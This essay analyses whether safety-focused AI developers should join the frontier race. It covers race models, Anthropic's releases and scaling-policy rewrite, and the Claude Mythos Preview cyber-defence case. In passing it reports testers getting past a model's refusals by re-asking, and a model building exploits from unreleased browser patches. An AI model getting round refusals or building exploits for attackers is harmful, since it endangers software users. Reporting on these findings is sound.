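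There is some experimental evidence for the assumption that competition raises *h*. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when behind, and their choices depended on what their opponent had just done. However, people playing a game have much less to lose than a company or a government.

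### Whether rivals respond to restraint

Two recent models lead to almost opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the thinking people do. The winner takes everything, but if the AI is misaligned, both players suffer the same catastrophe, which therefore doesn't affect whether a player would rather win or lose.

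In an invented example, a successful AI is worth 100 to the winner and costs 10 to deploy, and each player has an 80% chance of getting it right. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, deploying is worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30 on average, while letting the other player deploy is worth −100. If the loss is 5,000, the figures are −930 and −1,000. Deploying loses on average in both cases, but it is 70 better than letting the other player do it, whatever the size of the catastrophe.

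Tan then considers a player who believes its rival is less careful. If the rival has only a 70% chance of success, deploying first becomes 120 better when the loss from a catastrophe is 500, and 570 better when it is 5,000. Tan calls the extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of success, so a player who fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to go first.

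This is close to Karnofsky's argument for careful developers, and Tan presents it as a trap. The argument is sound if the player really is safer and its rival is about to deploy. But the premium includes only the benefit side of the break-even condition, *h* − *c*. The rival's chance of getting it right stays at 70% however hard the first player races, so the calculation leaves out any harm from making the rival hurry. If both players think they are the careful one, both see a premium.

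Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that enough danger can stop a race. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can pace themselves without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and what each firm expects of the other matters, as it does in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

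The models differ mainly in what the rival does when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival is already racing and will deploy if the other player waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can see each other and respond, so a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to do the same. Tan's model fits the minefield argument when it rests on the belief that rivals will never slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's might fit Company A and Company B, which would both love to go slowly.

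The danger of a race depends heavily on how much rivals know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new abilities until it releases them, because it can build a large lead before anyone reacts. In *Racing to the precipice*, knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger, but the teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't reward or punish one another afterwards. Transparency seems more likely to help where developers watch each other for years than in a final sprint.

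Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest to addressing whether a careful developer should enter the race. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part and racing gives them a chance to win.

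Adding another ordinary company to such a race therefore makes it more dangerous, but a cautious entrant can sometimes help. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Slowing competitors in this way would bring *h* below *r*, which is probably the best support in these models for a careful developer joining.

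But the benefit depends on rivals believing a developer's promise to go slowly, whereas Karnofsky's careful developer must stay fast enough to contain the others. He also thought that a company's commitments about when to stop should generally not be binding, and a competitor may have little reason to slow down for a company that can change its mind.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about what one developer can do alone. In his example, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms human experts at everything. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule limited all three companies' research to the level that was best for them jointly, the race would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would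 slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost.

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose other parameters so that companies would race at that speed. His figures therefore illustrate how much a common rule could matter under pessimistic assumptions. They are not a forecast. When he starts from a much shorter race or a much lower risk, no version of the competition he models reproduces the assumed speed.

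Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Audits could still make AI safer, but in the model they don't reduce what each company gains from going faster, so the race doesn't slow down.

One of Gan's results conflicts with Karnofsky's advice to guard information that could help the incautious catch up. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But the companies in the model share the same aims, so none is a reckless rival that could exploit what the others publish. Gan also points out that real companies publish late, keep some research private and can't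 stop foreign rivals from reading what they do publish.

### Mines nobody can see

Most of these models leave out the uncertainty that gives Karnofsky's minefield its name, which is about whether a system is dangerous. Teams in *Racing to the precipice* know exactly how likely a disaster is at every level of safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states know the risk of deploying each version of the technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see how far safety knowledge has advanced, and they face no danger if they stay behind it.

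Hidden dangers reduce the benefit of having a careful developer win. Suppose that 12 of the careless developer's original 20 percentage points of risk come from flaws that nobody yet knows how to find. Then the careful developer can't get its risk below 12%. With a 30% chance of winning and a rival whose risk has risen to 22%, joining would lower the overall risk by one percentage point instead of 1.6. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that care makes almost no difference with present methods, *c* is about the same as *h*, and joining can't help.

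Developers sometimes learn about hidden dangers by letting others go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay releasing AI to learn from their rivals' trials, although an advantage for the first to release can also make them release too early. Waiting to learn from others' accidents works well when people survive them, but not if the first accident kills everybody.

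Uncertainty also affects who decides to join. Suppose three developers would each have a true 16% chance of causing a disaster if they won, but they estimate it at 10%, 16% and 22%, which is right on average. With the other numbers as before, joining lowers the total risk only if the developer's own risk is below about 15%. The second and third developers stay out. The first joins and raises the total risk from 20% to 20.2%, because it underestimated how dangerous its own AI was.

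## Whether careful developers sped up the race, and what their leads bought

Companies' releases give some evidence of how much a careful developer hurries its rivals and how long it can stay ahead of them. Anthropic's releases are the most useful to examine because its leaders wrote early on that they did not want to speed up AI, and because in April 2026 the company had a clear lead in one dangerous ability and tried to use it for defence.

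### What Anthropic promised and what it released

Some of Anthropic's founders had already sped AI up a good deal while at OpenAI. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic credits members of its founding team with working out the scaling laws in 2019. From these, developers learned that they could predictably make an AI system more capable just by making it larger and training it on more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model.

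A press report that Matuschak quotes in his notes attributes the split between Anthropic's founders and OpenAI to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. By founding Anthropic in 2021, they gave OpenAI a new competitor and deprived it of some of the people who had built its best model. Judging whether that sped up the race requires weighing both effects and guessing what the founders would have done if they had stayed.

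Amodei later gave a stronger reason for holding back the first Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, than the company had given in 2023. On a podcast, as NDTV reported, he said Anthropic had worried that a release "would kick off an arms race" and leave it too little time to build such systems safely. This fits reasonably well with the 2023 statement, in which Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. If an early Claude would have set off the same rush of investment, Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush by nine months at most, until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

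Several people who talked to Anthropic around that time came away believing in a firmer policy. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but sell only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to move first. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, had a similar impression, which a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* quotes as a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, another commenter reported that an employee had described a plan to stay near the front of the pack so that Anthropic's research was relevant, but not at the very front, where it might make the race worse. The commenter found the plan plausible but suspected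 that the first Claude had been better than anything else the public could use.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, claiming "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and saying that Opus, the largest version, beat its peers on most common tests. The commenter who quoted Moskovitz's impression thought the evidence suggested that Amodei had lied to Moskovitz. An Anthropic employee answered that the policy had always been looser than people remembered. He said the company meant to think carefully about when to release models and to advance their abilities for the sake of safety research. Another participant replied that a different employee had told him the stricter version was widespread in 2022. Critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone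 to catch.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the promise as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" but "not a hard public commitment", and faults the company for never clearing up the confusion. That account seems about right. Nobody has produced a written promise, so the charge that Anthropic broke one is weak. But several people separately heard much the same thing, and at least one of them had invested in the company. Its leaders probably described an intention in private that listeners took for a policy, and did not correct them when the intention changed.

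By June 2026, Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is based on many tests, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its flagship model, Kimi-K3, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed third on the same index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

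### Who else was speeding AI up

ChatGPT started the rush that Amodei says Anthropic had feared. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, which anybody could download, alter and run. Musk founded xAI the same year, and by July 2025 its best model was about a month behind the frontier, by one calculation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

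Google, Meta and DeepSeek had strong reasons to compete whether or not Anthropic existed. Google hurried to answer ChatGPT before Claude was on sale. Meta and DeepSeek gave away their models' weights, whereas Anthropic sells access to Claude. On this record, most of the blame for the rush of 2023 does not belong to Anthropic.

People who worry about AI share some responsibility for the race, because they helped found and fund OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT prompted its competitors to move faster. Safety-focused companies plainly sped up the race if OpenAI counts as one, but this is much less certain if only Anthropic does.

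The size of Anthropic's lead puts a rough limit on how far its own models have moved the frontier. If the leading company disappeared, the most capable AI would be its nearest rival's, so when its lead is a few months, its own models have moved the frontier forward by only a few months. This leaves out anything rivals did because of the company, such as raising more money or copying its techniques. Hoffman's objection to OpenAI was about effects of this kind.

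Release dates help only a little in judging whether careful developers sped up the race. Anthropic announced its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-5.5 in response, so the two companies were already nearly level. But they had been competing for five years by then, and nobody can tell from the dates whether OpenAI would have reached that point as soon without competition from Anthropic.

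### How long a lead lasts

A developer's lead over open-weight models, which anyone can download, matters in some ways more than its lead over other careful companies. Once open-weight models catch up, people the developer would never have accepted as customers can get similar abilities without its safeguards.

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Epoch AI separately estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The difference in score is about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

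In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model that was best at hacking was GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It did about as well on short tasks as a Claude model released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier.

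| Measured by | What was behind what | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind US, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
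| AISI | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap also depends on the tests. Across 17 of them, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. The gap was smallest around the time of DeepSeek's R1. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but judged it significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

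Progress has also become faster, so a lead of the same length now means a larger gap in capability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the slower pace, a developer six months ahead could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival could, compared with about 2.4 times at the faster pace. At the faster pace, defenders would have the same six months to prepare for a larger increase in capability.

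Once an open-weight model catches up, its developer can't withdraw it. AISI's testers got past most of the refusals they met in a DeepSeek model by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on the DeepSeek model, which did not get as far.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest real case of defensive deployment began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that part of this was already public because an unfinished blog post had leaked through a badly configured website.

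The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, mostly without human help, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

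Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

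This is close to what Karnofsky wanted Magma to do with its AI. The one large difference is that he imagined a developer quickly releasing a system it had made safe, while Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general use and so relied on choosing who could use it.

Anthropic kept Claude back in 2022 without much publicity, but when it withheld Mythos, it advertised what the model could do. Defenders needed to know about the danger to prepare for it, but the publicity also informed rivals and attackers. Anthropic added that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, which may encourage a race. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

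Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This suggests that Anthropic led OpenAI by about four months in exploitation, though the intervals overlap.

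Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws, because the best models had already nearly mastered every good public test of it. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic and its partners had also begun to spend far more on looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Epoch thought the model's advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

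### How quickly rivals caught up

When it announced Mythos, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A week later AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, while Mythos had completed it in three. No earlier model had completed it. Axios concluded that the head start for defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

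That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, against three for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. Epoch identified the newer version as the one Glasswing's partners were using. Both sides of the argument over OpenAI's progress therefore had sound results, but partly for different models. The same confusion could affect Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead, because the company looked months ahead or nearly level depending on the version and the test.

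OpenAI restricted its strongest hacking tools too. On 7 May it began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version with fewer safeguards, to people who protect critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). The public could use the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, with strict safeguards. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). On 11 May OpenAI announced Daybreak, a defensive project that SoftwareReviews likened to Glasswing (*GPT-5.5-Cyber*). Amodei could fairly count this as some evidence for his race to the top, but it isn't strong evidence, because OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders also covered an earlier model, GPT-5.4, and both companies were responding to the same danger.

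Anthropic's own restriction did not last much longer. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of a model like Mythos. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Fable 5 came with classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, a version without them, only to selected partners.

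The general release came only 18 days after the warning about safeguards. Anthropic had said it hoped to release such a model soon, so it may already have nearly finished the safeguards it wanted, or it may have settled for less. The US government also had doubts, and soon placed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models. The company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after what Bove (2026) called a standoff in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

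### What nine weeks bought

Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. By the seventh week, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (May 2026). Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

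Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

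Anthropic gave reasons to expect that number to rise. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and some fix flaws without announcing the fix. But the company admitted that the main difficulty was having too few people to check reports and write fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic kept models of this class from the public for nine weeks, which is shorter than even the customary 90 days.

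The figures were no better almost five months into the project, when Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws. Of 26,153 findings, Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. Even the higher one is under 2% of the findings. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude judged 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%, which casts doubt on Epoch's view that Mythos was good at judging severity.

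Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, he thinks AI tools are very valuable for finding flaws. Schneier had complained in May that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says it can't publish details of unfixed flaws without helping attackers. That's reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the most impressive claims until much later.

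Anthropic's lead therefore gave large companies a chance to repair their own products, and gave open-source maintainers a long list of unfinished repairs. More time would probably have helped the maintainers only if someone had also paid for more people to do the work. A careful developer can use AI to find flaws much faster, but the slowest step, in this case repair, still limits how much safer anyone becomes.

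Meanwhile, attackers were catching up. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models might match the best closed ones at finding bugs in about six months. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws, and beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At first Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

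That score probably overstates the model's ability. Epoch had warned in June that the best models were already close to the highest score they could reach on CyberGym, so a narrow win there means little. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploitation, GLM-5.3 trailed both American models. Epoch's wider index puts it six or seven months behind the best closed models. Counting back from August, that would make it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

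A model that far behind can still do damage. On 29 October Epoch published an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and users without the update are still exposed.

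## Whether careful developers stay careful under competition

A developer with a lead of a few months loses part of that lead with every precaution it takes. Karnofsky's case for having careful developers at the frontier assumes that they will keep taking precautions as their rivals close in. Outsiders can't see a company's intentions, but they can track changes in its published policies. Anthropic has the longest record of this kind. It published the first responsible scaling policy, and by March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, which studies AI governance.

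### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the policy's promise "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the safeguards for that model's level. In May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

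Anthropic's policy always had an exception for competition, which the company later widened. In 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that if it used this exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

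Anthropic changed other parts of the policy as its models improved. It had originally committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Two months later it brought in the ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. In the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions, and that few employees were capable of such a theft.

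Each change had a plausible reason, and Anthropic published them all. It also reported its lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. But a company that writes its own rules can find good reasons to change a rule that is about to constrain it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it will promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

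On security, Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it promises to do alone. For AI that could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that every developer have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced thieves. This probably means something close to Security Level 4 on a scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that developers guard against theft by the most capable states and against misuse by their own chief executives. Anthropic expects to lead the industry at that stage, but writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

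Two kinds of document replace the pause commitment. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. One goal was to build a system that could find ways past Anthropic's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough for a reader to see what success would mean, though Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

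Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own are very dangerous but go ahead anyway, partly because other companies' systems would pose the danger regardless. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to alert the public and obtain regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the report. These requirements resemble METR's 2023 escape clause, except that Anthropic makes its admission publicly.

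Anthropic justifies the rewrite with the minefield argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Karnofsky made much the same argument in 2022 to explain why careful developers should build powerful AI, and Anthropic now uses it to explain why a careful developer can't promise to stop. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

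### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which other companies' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to act. The table follows version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
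| All close competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every one of them can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is much better and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses the term for AI that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace is demanding. If developers normally achieved a ninefold gain in a year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, they would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in the same time. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold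 as crossed if AI was only keeping up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research before either promise applied.

The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make a model safe, it would wait for up to six months and then be free to continue with the safety work unfinished. This is roughly what Karnofsky advised Magma to do with its lead. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have waited all nine months unless it had invoked the exception.

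The table doesn't cover a competitor that is close behind and careless, or one whose safeguards outsiders can't judge. The minefield picture describes this situation, and in it Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The appendix also requires clear or strong evidence about rivals, who have good reason to keep their progress secret. If Anthropic can't tell how far behind its rivals are or how careful they are, it has no duty to delay.

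Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had none. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if its competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. With perfect information, the two rules might often lead to the same result. But when the evidence is unclear, the new rule favours continuing where the old one favoured waiting.

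### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for the change since February 2025. He accepts that the old policy led many people to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause. He says Anthropic was responsible for that impression and wishes the company had never given it.

He says these policies were mainly meant to give companies an urgent reason to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to help people agree about the dangers. He says none of these aims depended on one company stopping alone, and that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. His earlier writing mostly supports this. In 2023 he hoped that conditional promises would lead to regulation, and METR's proposal already contained an escape clause. But Anthropic's policy contained a promise to pause, and readers had no reason to interpret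 that promise in light of the private hopes of someone who had helped develop the general idea before joining the company.

Karnofsky also argues that nobody could have met the highest standards in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would have abilities for which the policy seemed to require protection against theft by states. He saw no way to provide that protection except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while others carried on. He compares setting goals to running five kilometres, which he would do faster by trying to beat his own best time than by trying to set a world record. In his view, the goals that had worked were the hard but possible ones, such as making it difficult for users to get past the filters against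 chemical and biological weapons.

His most troubling argument is that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If the company had declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure for the company to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think it made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

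On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic (2026) conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of misaligned models. Two weeks later the rewritten policy dropped the threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the danger anyway, so it had done much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Karnofsky could cite the episode as proof that the thresholds were unworkable, while his critics could cite it as proof that Anthropic removes them when its models get close.

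If Karnofsky is right about the distortion, a company can't be trusted to judge its own models whenever it might lose a great deal by answering honestly. He would reduce that loss. Governments could instead give the decision to someone who wouldn't bear the loss. Anthropic recommends this for the industry, saying that outside bodies should decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

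Karnofsky doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anybody. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping amateurs make biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused during this uncertainty would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, but isn't confident that he could define them in advance. He doesn't believe that a policy setting out such circumstances would make any leading company slow down much, and thinks it better to admit this.

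Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the company had misjudged how much governments would do by 2026 and was looking for promises that would still have some effect. Karnofsky says that weak regulation was already well known by then and that he was mainly correcting design flaws.

### The case against the change

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". They were alluding to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some of them said the company would pause if it couldn't protect its models from hackers working for a state.

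Mowshowitz also cites a public exchange from 2023. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words, but the critic still has a good point, since the policy doesn't settle when Anthropic will pause if the company can move the lines.

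Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward, and later that its scaling policy was the reason to trust it. The company has now abandoned both assurances, though it seems to have put only the second in writing.

However, few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to drop it, but he also thought people should hold Anthropic to account for having made the promise. He wants the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, though he thinks it would be strange to do so merely because of the policy. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the rules when they became inconvenient.

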